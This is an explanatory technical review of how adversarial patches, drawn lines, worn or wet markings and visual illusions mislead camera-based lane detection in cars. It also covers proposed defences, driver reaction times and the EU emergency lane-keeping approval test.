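On LaneATT and UltraFast, the white line worked better than the patch, which required full access to the model to calculate. Sato and Chen suggest that LaneATT may be sensitive to straight lines because it starts from straight candidate lines, but they tested only one model of this family, so they could not tell whether the others share the weakness.

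In a shorter workshop version of the comparison, Sato and colleagues remark that Tesla and OpenPilot both chose the types of detector that resist drawn lines better. The Tesla Model S classifies every pixel, as SCNN does, and OpenPilot computes curves, as PolyLaneNet does. However, the comparison included neither product, so the researchers inferred their resistance from research models of the same types. The dirt-patch study gives some direct support for OpenPilot, since solid white lines often failed to divert it. The inference is weak for Tesla, because SCNN followed the drawn line in more than half the cases and a real Tesla had followed stickers at a crossroads.

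Even PolyLaneNet's good result may partly reflect a poor search, which evidently missed lines that would have worked. When the researchers tested PolyLaneNet with lines designed against LaneATT, the car left its path to one side or the other in 90 per cent of cases. With lines designed against PolyLaneNet itself, it did so in only 48 per cent.

The set-up also differed from production systems in that none of the four models uses earlier images and the planned path was the midpoint between the detected lines, without OpenPilot's predicted path. The models were trained on a different set of road images, which probably contributed to the failures that occurred without any attack. The percentages are useful for comparing detectors but are not failure rates for cars on sale.

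### Measuring the drive instead of the picture

The measure that Sato and Chen proposed for judging detectors is the end-to-end lateral deviation:

D = max |L(t) − C(t)|, for all t up to T

L(t) is the car's sideways position at time t, and C(t) is the position of the lane centre at the same point along the road. The vertical bars mean that deviations to the left and right count equally. D is the car's largest distance from the lane centre during the period T, which Sato and Chen set at one second, or 20 images. The calculation runs in a closed loop, so each steering movement changes the next image.

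They annotated 100 one-second clips of driving at more than 48 km/h and ran all four detectors on them, with and without a calculated patch. They also calculated the benchmark's accuracy score.

| Detector | Accuracy, normal | Deviation, normal | Accuracy, with patch | Deviation, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 93% | 0.21 m | 68% | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 92% | 0.18 m | 60% | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 78% | 0.20 m | 59% | 0.38 m |
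| LaneATT | 89% | 0.21 m | 51% | 0.72 m |

In normal driving, PolyLaneNet was 15 percentage points less accurate than SCNN but kept the car just as close to the centre. With the patch, it kept the car closer to the centre than any other model did, although two of the others were more accurate.

Sato and Chen also calculated, for each detector, the correlation between accuracy and deviation across the 100 clips. A correlation of 1 or −1 means an exact straight-line relationship, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. Without an attack, the correlations were between −0.55 and −0.65, both for accuracy and for a related score called F1. The negative sign means that the car tended to stay closer to the centre in clips where the detector was more accurate. These correlations are therefore evidence against the conclusion that Sato and Chen draw from them, that gains on the benchmark may have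 made lane keeping worse.

Their results with the patch support a different criticism of the benchmark. With the patch, the correlations of accuracy and F1 with deviation ranged from −0.28 to 0.08, and only three of the eight were statistically significant. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. Accuracy and F1 account for 30 to 42 per cent of the variation in deviation in normal scenes, but at most 8 per cent under attack. A high score is therefore some evidence that a detector will keep the car centred on an ordinary road, but hardly any evidence that it will do so on an altered one.

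Further training can change the ranking of the detectors. Sato and Chen trained all four further on 100 other clips from the same set of recordings. In normal driving, the deviations stayed the same or shrank. With the patch, they grew for three of the four detectors, and PolyLaneNet's rose from 0.38 to 0.54 metres, slightly more than SCNN's 0.52. A software update that improves everyday lane keeping could therefore make a car easier to mislead, and a test done before the update would not show this.

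Simulating every drive takes a lot of computing, so Sato and Chen devised a shortcut for use while training a detector:

P = 1/T × max |L̃(t) − C(t)|

Here the program uses the detector's output for only one image and moves the car one step. It then lets the car follow the true lane centre for T images and records the largest deviation, where L̃(t) is the car's simulated position. Under attack, P correlated with D at 0.93 to 0.97. However, D is more practical for approval, because a technical service could measure a car's distance from the lane centre on a track with positioning equipment, while calculating accuracy or P requires the detector's output, which is inside the manufacturer's software.

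D can also miss a failure. Blazevic and colleagues programmed their simulated car to brake when the software detected no lanes. The patch stopped two of the detectors from finding any lanes, so the car braked to a halt near the middle of its lane, with a deviation of 0.07 metres or less. By this measure the drive was nearly perfect, even though the car had stopped on the road when its target speed was 100 km/h. A test therefore needs to record speed and braking as well. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on end-to-end planners in a simulator, combines the distance from the lane centre at each step with how much of the route the car completed and which traffic rules it broke.

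### How long the driver has

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has a gap of (3.5 − 1.8) / 2 = 0.85 metres on either side. In this example, a false lane makes the system steer to a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², which builds up at 5 m/s³ (the jerk). The acceleration and jerk figures correspond to limits in the UN rules on continuous steering assistance.

1. The acceleration reaches 3 m/s² after 3 / 5 = 0.6 seconds.
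2. By then the car has moved 5 × 0.6³ / 6 = 0.18 metres sideways and has a sideways speed of 5 × 0.6² / 2 = 0.9 m/s.
3. It has 0.67 metres left. At a constant 3 m/s², the remaining time x follows from 0.9x + 1.5x² = 0.67, which gives x = 0.43 seconds.

The car's side reaches the line after about 1.0 second, moving sideways at 2.2 m/s. That time is close to the average of 0.9 seconds in the dirt-patch simulations, which used a different car, lane width and steering limit.

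Constant jerk is a simplification. Real steering does not start and stop so abruptly, the car's body responds with some delay, and a false lane may take several images to form, all of which add time. A car that is already off-centre has less. The next table keeps the jerk at 5 m/s³ and changes the other assumptions:

| Gap to the line | Highest sideways acceleration | Time to the line |
|---|---|---|
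| 0.85 m | 3 m/s² | 1.0 s |
| 0.55 m | 3 m/s² | 0.9 s |
| 0.85 m | 1 m/s² | 1.4 s |
| 0.85 m | 0.5 m/s² | 1.9 s |

Cutting the acceleration to a sixth less than doubles the time. The false lane also does not have to look odd. At 130 km/h a car covers 36 metres in a second, so a lane that drifts sideways by 0.85 metres over that distance is enough, and its average angle to the real lane is only about 1.3 degrees.

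The sticker study uses a driver reaction time of 1.20 to 1.35 seconds, and the patch studies use an average of 2.5 seconds. These figures come from other sources, and none of the studies timed people taking over from a car that was following a false line. If the driver begins to act 1.20 to 1.35 seconds after the car starts to swerve, the car in the example is already 0.4 to 0.85 metres over the line. After 2.5 seconds it would be more than 7 metres to the side, if the false lane kept bending for that long.

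The driver also notices the swerve only after it has begun. After 0.3 seconds the car has moved only 2 centimetres sideways, but its sideways acceleration has reached 1.5 m/s², which an attentive driver would probably feel. The car would leave its lane 0.7 seconds later, and the driver has to stop the sideways movement before then. To do so by steering back at the same 3 m/s², the driver would have to start no later than about 0.8 seconds after the swerve begins, even if the acceleration could reverse instantly.

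To react earlier, the driver would have to distrust the road surface before the car moves. Few people in the still-image study would have taken over before reaching the fainter dirt-like patterns, so most drivers in the example would probably be too late to keep the car in its lane. If the next lane is empty, a driver who acts after a second and a half can usually steer back without a crash, but an oncoming truck leaves no time for that.

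If the driver cannot be relied on to react within a second, the system has to catch the error itself. Researchers have tried or proposed several ways to do this.

### Checking each detected line

Lane verification adds a small program after the detector that checks whether each detected line is real. In *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Ju and Wagner fit a curve to the detected points and cut out a narrow strip of the image along it. They straighten the strip to remove the effects of bends and perspective, and a three-layer neural network then classifies it as real or fake. They trained the network on strips along real lines and along curves that start at a real line and veer away. The program works with any detector and lowered the processing rate only from 29.8 to 27 images per second.

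At a setting that rejected about 5 per cent of genuine lines, the program caught 96 per cent of false lines produced by slight changes across the whole image. It caught 90 per cent when the attacker also tried to fool the verifier. It caught about 98 per cent or more of false lines produced by patches, even with such an attacker.

But at a 5 per cent error rate, a system that checks two lines in each of 20 images per second, or 40 lines a second, would reject two genuine lines every second if the errors were evenly spread. In practice the errors would probably cluster on difficult stretches of road, where the car might lose a real line for seconds at a time. With a setting that rejected only 1 per cent of genuine lines, the program missed half of the whole-image attacks by an attacker who knew about it, and 7 to 10 per cent of the patches.

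Xu and colleagues tested their program on recorded images and did not drive a car, even in simulation. They leave open what the car should do after rejecting a line. The program looks for detected lines that have no proper marking under them, which is what a calculated pattern produces. It would probably accept a line created by a sticker or a strip of real road paint in the wrong place, because that line has a marking under it.

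### Planning for an uncertain lane

Another approach accepts that the detector may be wrong and makes the car steer more cautiously. The uncertainty-based method for OpenPilot starts from the drop in confidence near a patch. When overall confidence falls below a threshold, a second network estimates how uncertain each point on the lane lines is. It adds two components:

σ²(total) = σ²(model) + σ²(data)

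The data component reflects noise in the image, and the network learns to estimate it during training. To obtain the model component, the software analyses the image 20 times, each time with a random fifth of the network's units switched off, and measures how much the answers differ. If the data component is 0.3 metres and the model component 0.4 metres, the total is 0.5 metres.

The software then moves both lane edges inwards by the total. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the area the car treats as safe narrows ahead of it into a rough triangle. When planning the path, the software gives more weight to the line with less uncertainty. If the uncertainties along the left line add up to 1 and those along the right line to 3, the left line gets three quarters of the weight. The software also keeps the results from the last seven images, which cover about a third of a second, and uses the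 most confident one. Finally, the car brakes.

The modification to OpenPilot reduced the lateral deviation under attack by 67 per cent on recordings of a straight highway at 72 km/h. In a driving simulator, the original version strayed 0.8 to 1.2 metres, while the modified version strayed 0.1 to 0.4 metres and stayed in its lane.

The braking is the weak point, because below the confidence threshold the software applies its maximum deceleration, which on a busy motorway could cause the kind of crash it is meant to prevent. Worn paint or glare might also lower confidence, and the published tests do not show how often the car would brake for such reasons. These tests used the ordinary dirt-like patch, but an attacker who knew of the threshold could look for a pattern that bends the detected lane while confidence stays high, much as the redesigned stop-sign attack took account of braking distance.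 A clean false line might do this without any calculation, since it gives the detector strong contrast and straight edges.

Monitoring the computer would help even less. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, which used small model cars at 1 to 2 metres per second, proposes recognising attacks by their effects on steering, computing load and response time. Projected lane lines caused large steering deviations while the computing load stayed normal, so the load would not show that a car was following a false line.

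### Noise and training on altered images

Developers can also try to make the detector harder to fool. In adversarial training, they add altered images, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data so that the network learns to ignore the alterations. Adding random noise to the pixels may have a similar effect, because it disturbs the fine differences that a calculated pattern depends on. *Securing the Lane* (2025) tested both methods in the simulator that Blazevic and colleagues had used, with the same four detectors. Both significantly reduced the success of patch attacks without a loss of accuracy. Blurring the image, which also removes fine differences, worked less well.

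In earlier, less encouraging work, Sato and colleagues report that none of the methods that process the image before detection stopped the dirt-like patch without harming normal driving. The type of attack may explain the difference, since a patch calculated over many images is harder to disturb than one calculated for a single image. False lines pose a further difficulty. Training a network to ignore a faint pattern of dirt does little harm, but training it to ignore a white line in an unexpected place may teach it to ignore genuine lines at roadworks.

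### Comparing the lane with a map

A car that knows its position precisely can compare the lane it detects with a stored high-definition map, which records lanes to within centimetres. An unexpected bend in the detected lane would not match the map. Sato and Chen propose this defence but did not test it. They note that Level 4 vehicles typically take lane information from such maps. The map needs constant updating. After roadworks, the markings may be right and the map wrong, so the car needs a rule for deciding which to follow.

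Online map construction, in which the car draws its own map from its cameras, avoids the upkeep of a stored map. But the map is then no longer independent of the cameras, which is what made comparing the two useful. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* found that the programs tend to draw roads as symmetrical. Where one edge turned off and the other went straight, as at a fork, two widely used programs drew the road as symmetrical in about a third and 60 per cent of scenes respectively, without any interference.

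The researchers strengthened this tendency with a bright flashlight or a 3-by-2-metre roadside patch, using a search program to choose the location. They tested 100 asymmetrical scenes from recorded drives. Without interference, the car's planner failed to find a route to one or more of its goals in 27 per cent of scenes. With either the flashlight or the patch, this rose to 44 per cent. In a separate attack that made a turn appear to begin too early, a planned path crossed the real road edge in 27 per cent of scenes with the flashlight and 21 per cent with the patch, up from 10 per cent.

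The method also produced false maps on a real test vehicle in five places. Further training on asymmetrical roads made the programs more accurate and the attack less effective, so the weakness comes at least partly from a gap in the training data. The risk is wider where manufacturers combine maps from many cars. If one car uploads a false map, other cars may receive it and check their own cameras against it.

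### Other sensors

Radar and ultrasonic sensors cannot check a lane line, but they can detect a barrier or another car once the false lane leads the car towards it. There is little time left to react by then, as in the Camry test, where the collision warning came late or not at all.

Lidar, which scans the surroundings with laser pulses, can locate kerbs and barriers, which usually run parallel to the lane. It also measures how strongly the road reflects the laser, so in principle it could show that a projected line or a strip of sunlight is not a real marking, since neither changes the surface. But it would not distinguish a sticker made of reflective road tape from a genuine marking. In 2021, Sato and Chen named lidar as a possible defence but considered it too expensive for ordinary cars.

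In the map experiments, one program used lidar together with cameras, and the researchers interfered only with the cameras. The attack had less effect than on programs that used cameras alone, but the planner still failed to reach a goal in up to 27 per cent of scenes, and its path crossed the real road edge in up to 18 per cent. The correct lidar data did not prevent the error because the program relied on the cameras to recognise road edges and lines.

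## How do worn, wet and conflicting markings affect lane keeping?

Lane-keeping systems process degraded markings with the same software as deliberately altered ones, and degraded markings can have three effects. The system may still detect the line and steer normally. It may lose the line, stop assisting and show this on the dashboard, so that the driver can take over. Or it may keep assisting without any warning, because it has detected a wrong line or because the dashboard still shows a lane that is barely visible to the camera. Most field tests rely on the dashboard display, so they can count how often it shows a detected or lost line, but not how often it is wrong.

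### Contrast, headlights and water

A camera finds a line by its contrast with the road. By day, that contrast depends on how much light the paint and the asphalt scatter, which road engineers measure as a luminance coefficient, Qd. If the paint has a Qd of 104 and the asphalt 43, the contrast ratio is 104 / 43 = 2.4. Wear lowers the ratio because less paint remains, and pale asphalt lowers it even when the paint is new.

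At night, most of the light on a marking comes from the car's own headlamps, so the useful measure is retroreflectivity, the brightness of the line seen from the car per unit of light falling on it, in millicandelas per square metre per lux (mcd for short). Small glass beads in the marking send the light back, and traffic gradually wears them away. Water covers the beads and bends the light before it reaches them, so ordinary glass beads return much less of it. Standing water also reflects the headlight beam forwards and the lamps of oncoming cars into the camera.

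*Impact of improved lane marking properties on the performance of Lane Keeping* (den Otter, 2023) compared an old, partly worn line of white paint with three new products on RDW's test track at Lelystad. Three ordinary passenger cars drove along single lines of about 180 to 200 metres at roughly 80 km/h on two evenings in April 2023. On the second evening, a watering system kept the track wet. Cameras filmed the lane-keeping indicator on each dashboard, and the tests produced 414 valid runs.

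| Marking | Contrast ratio by day | Retroreflectivity, dry (mcd) | Retroreflectivity, wet (mcd) | Runs with the line detected throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old white paint | 2.4 | 32 | 18 | 61% |
| 3M standard tape | 5.7 | 653 | 289 | 73% |
| Triflex sprayed plastic | 4.4 | 786 | 371 | 79% |
| 3M all-weather tape | 4.3 | 1,614 | 1,026 | 82% |

Detection rose with retroreflectivity, but the tape with the best daytime contrast ranked third for detection. Each marking was tested in about 100 runs, so the differences between the new products may be due to chance, but the old paint clearly did worse.

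In darkness with no other lights, all three cars detected every line in all 87 runs, wet or dry, including the old paint. The problems came from light shining into the camera, which brightens both the line and the asphalt in the image and so reduces the contrast between them. The cars detected the line throughout in 93 per cent of runs with the low sun behind them, 70 per cent with the sun ahead, 65 per cent when they met cars with dipped headlights and 43 per cent when the oncoming cars used main beam. Over all light conditions, the rate was 87 per cent on the dry track and 58 per cent on the wet one.

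In many runs with oncoming cars, the indicator went out 20 to 40 metres before the first one, or 0.9 to 1.8 seconds at 80 km/h. With dipped headlights, it always came back on straight after the car had passed. The oncoming cars were parked for safety, so their lamps shone into the camera for longer than they would on a real road. The choice of car affected detection at least as much as the choice of marking, with rates of 58, 78 and 84 per cent for the three cars. The makers of the new markings supplied them and two of the cars. The test had no real rain and no complete lane.

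### Why good paint is not enough

Marking quality and detection are less closely linked on public roads. Van der Kooij (2021), in *Visibility of Lane Markings for Machine Vision*, drove each test vehicle over 460 kilometres of Dutch provincial roads. A car with an ordinary single camera detected both lines in 97 per cent of observations on dry nights and 87 per cent on wet nights. A car whose camera also used infrared detected both in 91 per cent of observations at sunset but 76 per cent on dry days.

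Neither contrast nor retroreflectivity had a statistically significant effect in these data. However, the lowest retroreflectivity on the route was 100 mcd, three times that of the old paint at Lelystad, so the test included hardly any very poor lines. Profiled markings, whose raised dots or drops let water drain away, increased the odds of detection six- to eightfold for the infrared camera and by less for the ordinary one.

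In a second Dutch test, two production cars differed widely in how well they detected lane markings on the same roads. Chaudhary (2021), in *Infrastructure Assessment for Operational Design Domain of Lane-Keeping System*, drove them along about 200 kilometres of provincial roads in January 2021. One failed to detect the lines only twice. The other detected them 57 per cent of the time, although the markings had a retroreflectivity above 150 mcd on 85 per cent of the route. The weaker car struggled in lanes narrower than 3 metres, at speeds below 60 km/h and where the left line was continuous and the right line dashed. At night, in lanes wider than 3 metres without that combination of lines, it detected 99.4 per cent of the markings.

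Wet roads made both cars drive less centrally and less steadily in their lane. They also lowered the weaker car's detection rate, but this effect disappeared once Chaudhary took lane width, speed and line type into account. Chaudhary's report contradicts itself on whether the weaker car detected lines better by day or by night. On roads without a central divider, the better car mostly drove 10 to 20 centimetres left of the lane centre, towards oncoming traffic, which the driver found very uncomfortable.

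Chaudhary also summarises SLAIN, a European project that ran its own detection software on images of roads and measured the reflectivity of the markings. Where the software detected the lines, 81 per cent of the road was in the best reflectivity class and 5 per cent in the worst. Where it missed them, 37 per cent was in the worst class. Poor reflectivity therefore makes a missed line more likely, but 48 per cent of the road with missed lines was still in the best class.

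The same review describes American research with similar findings. On a closed course at Texas A&M University, Pike and colleagues tested how a Mobileye camera detected markings of different wet reflectivity in continuous rain at night, with and without glare. In a follow-up, Stacy concluded that the camera's confidence scores could not be related to the usual measures of marking condition, because the supplier does not fully disclose how the camera works. In field tests with three production vehicles, Neumeister and Pape found that wet pavement had little effect, but a little snow on the lines severely impaired the systems, and in heavy rain all three vehicles failed to detect the lines.

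### Old lines and roadwork lines

Two sets of lines cause a different kind of error, because the camera may detect both clearly and the system must then select the valid one. If it mistakes an old line for the lane's edge, the planned path shifts while the dashboard still shows a detected lane.

Auto.cz's *Jak funguje nenáviděný Lane Assist* ("How the hated Lane Assist works") reports that in Czech motorway roadworks, cars of various makes ignored the yellow temporary lines and pulled the steering wheel towards the white ones. A developer at one carmaker explained that the camera was black and white, so it followed the brightest line. Tomáš Nouza, who leads an innovation team at the parts supplier Valeo, says that cameras now recognise temporary yellow lines and give them priority. But the newest cameras cost more, and not every new car has them. The priority rule also has to differ between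 countries, since yellow lines in the United States normally separate opposing traffic.

Roman Budský, a road-safety expert whom the magazine interviewed, says old lines remain very conspicuous on some Czech motorways and can confuse both people and machines in the dark and wet. He also recalls an older system that mistook tractor ruts for lane markings and tried to steer towards a farm's closed gates. These are anecdotes, and the Dutch tests recorded whether a car detected a line but not whether that line was valid, so how often production cars follow an outdated line is unknown.

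### Shadows, reflections and tyre marks

Other things on the road can resemble a line by chance. Sunlight through a railing leaves bright strips on the asphalt, an effect that someone can also create deliberately by shaping sunlight. Tyre marks and sealed cracks form long dark streaks, and a wet road can reflect a street light as a bright stripe.

To measure such effects, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, LanEvil++, from 94 scenes in a driving simulator. It contains 14 kinds of illusion in four groups, each at five levels of severity. They trained seven detectors on 40,000 clean images and tested them on about 50,000 others, with and without illusions. The table gives the average loss across the seven detectors, in percentage points. Accuracy is the share of points on the lines that are correct. F1 combines the share of real lines that a detector finds with the share of its detected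 lines that are real. A line counts as correctly detected only if more than 85 per cent of its points are correct.

| Group | Illusions | Loss of accuracy | Loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Traffic obstruction | Pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Shadow | Street lights, fences, railings, wires | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflection | Sun, street lights, vehicles | 6.9 | 13.4 |

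Zhang and colleagues call shadows the most disruptive group. Shadows did reduce accuracy the most, but reflections reduced F1 slightly more. Averaged over all illusions, the detectors lost 5.3 points of accuracy and 10.5 points of F1. The losses rose steeply with severity, from 2.5 points of accuracy and 6.9 of F1 on the mildest images to 19.1 and 33.9 on the most severe. In a small trial with one detector, combining two illusions raised the loss of accuracy only from 7.5 to 8.9 points.

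Steering tests gave worse results than these scores suggest. When the researchers connected OpenPilot to eight of the scenes, the car strayed more than 0.285 metres within 2.5 seconds in 92 per cent of frames with road damage. In one scene with tyre marks, it hit a wall. A car in the middle of a wide highway lane could exceed the 0.285-metre limit without leaving the lane.

LMDrive, which steers with a network that processes images and text together, failed in 77.5 per cent of test cases with illusions and 11.25 per cent without. When networks of this type answered questions about the scenes, shadows lowered their scores less than any other illusion, yet in one LMDrive run the shadow of a railing led to a crash. This suggests that a good score on questions about the road is weak evidence of safe steering.

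All these results come from simulation, except for trials with small robot vehicles on a model road. One robot completed 80 per cent of its runs when no illusions were present and 22.5 per cent when they were, but it moved at 0.2 metres per second and set its direction only twice a second. The benchmark is good evidence of which natural patterns cause the most trouble, but it is much less reliable for estimating how often they would divert a production car.

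### Losing the lane without a warning

Since drivers cannot see what the camera detects, they depend on the dashboard to know when the system has lost the lane. Yang and colleagues checked how far they can rely on it. Their recordings came from the part of a larger collection in which lane keeping is difficult, and covered Toyota, Lexus, Hyundai and Honda cars. For every second of driving they compared three signals:

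- O: the dashboard shows the lane as "not detected".
- C: OpenPilot's software, running on a separate camera on the windscreen, has low confidence in the lane lines.
- I: the driver makes a strong steering input within the next three seconds.

None of the three shows for certain that the markings were hard to detect, so the researchers estimated how often each was right from the way they agreed. Let π be the share of seconds in which the markings really were hard to detect. A signal's sensitivity, Se, is the chance that it is on in such a second, and its specificity, Sp, is the chance that it is off in any other second. The chance of seeing O and C on and I off is then:

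P = π × Se(O) × Se(C) × (1 − Se(I)) + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp(O)) × (1 − Sp(C)) × Sp(I)

Three on-off signals can form eight patterns. The patterns' shares add up to one, so only seven are independent, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns: π, three sensitivities and three specificities. The multiplication assumes that the signals make their errors independently. Two cameras looking at the same road may well fail together, which would make the dashboard look better than it is.

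| | All cars | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-detect seconds in which the dashboard showed "not detected" | 47% | 46% | 44% | 79% |
| Periods of low confidence in which it never did | 50% | 50% | 54% | 10% |
| Seconds per driving hour with low confidence but a "detected" display | 216 | 271 | 209 | 37 |

When the dashboard reacted to a period of low confidence, it usually did so immediately. When it didn't react, it showed a detected lane for the whole period. Honda's result comes from one model and little more than an hour of driving, but it suggests that fuller reporting is possible.

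The dashboard also gave many needless warnings. The markings were hard to detect in 13 per cent of seconds. The display showed "not detected" in 47 per cent of those seconds and, wrongly, in 16 per cent of the rest. The share of "not detected" readings that were justified is therefore (0.13 × 0.47) / (0.13 × 0.47 + 0.87 × 0.16), or about 30 per cent. Drivers who see many needless warnings may start to ignore them or switch the system off.

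Worn paint had no consistent effect on the display. Hyundai's cars showed "not detected" for 23 per cent of seconds on faded lines and 14 per cent on clear ones, but Toyota's showed it for 21 per cent on faded lines and 31 per cent on clear ones. The share of time is a poor measure of detection problems, because one ten-second loss counts the same as ten one-second losses. Toyota's display switched to "not detected" about as often on faded lines as on clear ones but seemed to switch back sooner.

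In 78 per cent of the silent seconds, when confidence was low but the display showed "detected", the driver was already steering, usually through a sharp turn. In the other 22 per cent, about 48 seconds per driving hour, the driver applied little torque to the wheel. In 46 per cent of these cases, the car moved sideways by more than 50 centimetres over the next three seconds, compared with 6 per cent when the display and the separate camera agreed that the lane was visible. After adjusting for speed, road curvature and car model, Yang and colleagues found that the car's position in the lane varied about 60 per cent more. More than a third of these seconds occurred on clear markings, so repainting would not remove the problem.

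The researchers think the case that most needs attention is when the driver is not steering and gets no signal, because a lane departure is most likely then. Their reasoning is convincing, but they may have overestimated the car's movement, because the separate camera also supplied the car's position and its readings are noisier when its confidence is low. They reply that the difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight, but even there they were looking at seconds of low confidence. The median speed was only 36 km/h, and low torque does not prove that the lane-keeping system was steering. The car's own camera may also have still detected the lane when the separate camera could not.

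Following a wrong line is probably worse in a single event than silently losing the markings, after which the car may only drift, because the system steers the car out of its lane. None of these studies compares how often the two failures happen or what crashes result from each. In both cases the driver gets no warning, unlike when the system announces that it has lost the markings.

### What road authorities must provide

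Since its amendment in 2019, the EU directive on road infrastructure safety management has required member states to pay specific attention, when setting their procedures for markings and signs, to how well human drivers and driver assistance systems can read and detect them. The directive covers the trans-European network, motorways and other primary roads. It sets no minimum for reflectivity or contrast. It gave a group of experts until June 2021 to assess whether common specifications would be useful, and it allows the European Commission to adopt them.

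The commonly cited figures for lane markings are recommendations. Den Otter cites the European Road Federation, an industry body, which considers a contrast ratio of 3:1 sufficient and advises 4:1 to allow for glare. Another rule of thumb, "150 by 150", is that lines should be 150 millimetres wide and have a retroreflectivity of 150 mcd. Most of Chaudhary's route met the retroreflectivity value, but one car still missed the lines 43 per cent of the time.

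A 2022 rule of the US Federal Highway Administration requires road agencies to use a method designed to keep lane lines at 50 mcd or more on roads with speed limits of at least 35 mph (56 km/h). It recommends 100 mcd for limits of 70 mph (113 km/h) and above. Agencies may leave out roads with fewer than 6,000 vehicles a day and roads where street lighting makes the markings visible enough. The rule gave agencies until September 2026 to put a method in place. It does not guarantee that every line meets the figure at all times.

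These values apply to dry roads and reflect what human drivers need at night. The old paint at Lelystad would have failed the American minimum, yet all three cars detected it in the dark with no other lights present. They often lost far better markings on a wet track when headlights shone at the cars. Neither the directive nor the American rule sets a value for that situation. A carmaker therefore cannot assume that the lines its customers meet will be as clear as those in an approval test.

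## What must an emergency lane-keeping system pass?

To pass the track test, an emergency lane-keeping system (ELKS) has to handle only lines in good condition. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) sets out this test and the technical requirements for the ELKS that EU law makes compulsory in cars and vans. It has applied since July 2022.

Under this regulation, an ELKS must be able to warn the driver at least between 65 and 130 km/h. It must also be able to correct the vehicle's path, by steering or by braking individual wheels, at least between 70 and 130 km/h.

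The duty to correct applies only at solid lines. Drivers may cross dashed lines, and the Commission considered it particularly difficult for current technology to tell whether a driver is doing so on purpose. Needless corrections might prompt drivers to switch the system off, so a warning is enough at a dashed line. On a motorway, where dashed lines normally separate the lanes, the duty to correct therefore applies mostly at the edge lines.

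### The track

For the correction test, a technical service needs:

- a flat, dry asphalt or concrete surface without irregularities such as large cracks, manhole covers or reflective studs, for 3 metres on either side of the lane's centre and until 30 metres past the end of the test
- at least 2,000 lux of light, which in practice means daylight, without sunlight blinding the sensors
- an air temperature between 5 and 45 °C, and no fog or other weather that hides the markings
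- a solid line of standard material, in good condition and at least 3.5 metres from any other lane marking.

These conditions make the test repeatable, so if two laboratories get different results, the cause is probably the car and not the road. They also remove most of what made cars lose or confuse lines in the field tests. The 3.5-metre rule excludes both an old line left beside a new one and a false line, so a technical service that stuck a false line inside the lane would no longer be running the prescribed test.

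The test may use other conditions, such as a lower temperature, only if the manufacturer wants this and the technical service agrees. The authority cannot insist on rain or worn paint. However, if the driver can adjust how late the system intervenes, the technical service must test the latest setting, which is the harder case.

### One run

The test driver follows the line at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second. To make the car drift towards the line at 0.5 m/s, the driver must turn it by 0.5 / 20 = 0.025 radians, about 1.4 degrees. The regulation requires a curve with a radius of at least 1,200 metres, and at that radius the turn takes 30 metres. The driver then stops applying force to the steering wheel, for example by letting go, and the car keeps drifting in a straight line.

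The car passes if the outer edge of its tyre goes no more than 0.3 metres beyond the inner edge of the line. Without any correction, a car drifting at 0.5 m/s would move that far sideways in 0.6 seconds, while travelling 12 metres along the road. At the slower test drift of 0.2 m/s, it would take 1.5 seconds and 30 metres.

The system doesn't have to steer hard. If it starts to act only when the tyre reaches the line and slows the drift evenly, it needs a sideways acceleration of

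a = v² / (2d) = 0.5² / (2 × 0.3) = 0.42 m/s²

where v is the drift speed and d the allowance. That is about a seventh of the 3 m/s² that counts as a firm turn. Stopping the drift this way takes 1.2 seconds, twice as long as the allowance would last without correction, because the sideways speed falls steadily to zero. The system's main task is to detect the line and the drift in time.

The regulation prescribes drifts to the left and right, each at 0.2 and 0.5 m/s, so a technical service can complete the test in four runs. Four runs provide little evidence of reliability, because a system that failed one run in ten at random would have a 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, chance of passing them all.

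The manufacturer covers most of the remaining range with documents:

| Condition | Required performance | Driven on the track | Covered on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 70 to 130 km/h | 72 km/h | Other speeds |
| Drift | 0.2 to 0.5 m/s, or 0.2 to 0.3 m/s above 100 km/h | 0.2 and 0.5 m/s | Other drift speeds |
| Type of solid line | All types in the UN catalogue | One type is enough | Other types |
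| Load | Any | One agreed load | Other loads |
| Light | Any that does not blind the sensors | At least 2,000 lux | Darkness, in the safety audit |
| Worn, wet or conflicting lines | No limit set | Nothing | Safety audit |

A pass shows that the camera, software, and steering or brakes work together well enough to turn a real car away from a clear line. This is useful evidence because a serious fault in any of these parts would probably make the car fail the test.

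But the car is leaving its lane in every run of this test. The test therefore measures missed corrections, and no run checks whether the system stays passive when it should. Suppose a car drives straight along the middle of its lane at 72 km/h and a false line runs towards its path at an angle of 1.4 degrees. The gap between tyre and line then shrinks at 0.5 m/s, as in the approval test, so a system that reacts as it did on the track will steer away from the false line. The software could tell the two cases apart using other signals that show whether the car has just turned, but the regulation doesn't require it to.

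The test also does not show whether an ELKS would keep a car in its lane when another system is steering it out. When the continuously steering system in the earlier example followed a false lane, the car reached the line at a sideways speed of 2.2 m/s, more than four times the fastest drift in the test. Stopping that sideways movement within 0.3 metres would take a deceleration of about 8 m/s², close to the limit of tyre grip on a dry road. The ELKS might not act at all, because the regulation lets it switch itself off while another assistance function controls the steering.

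### Roads without usable markings

The European Commission does not require an ELKS to work where there are no lane markings, so a system that does nothing on an unmarked road complies. The Commission reasoned that existing systems depend on detecting markings and that nobody can therefore guarantee their performance where markings are absent.

The regulation also does not require the system to alert the driver when it finds no line. It requires a warning light when the system has a fault, such as a misaligned sensor, or has been switched off, manually or automatically. A fault-free system that is switched on but cannot detect a worn line meets neither condition. The silent losses that Yang and colleagues counted on the dashboards of production cars would therefore not in themselves breach the regulation.

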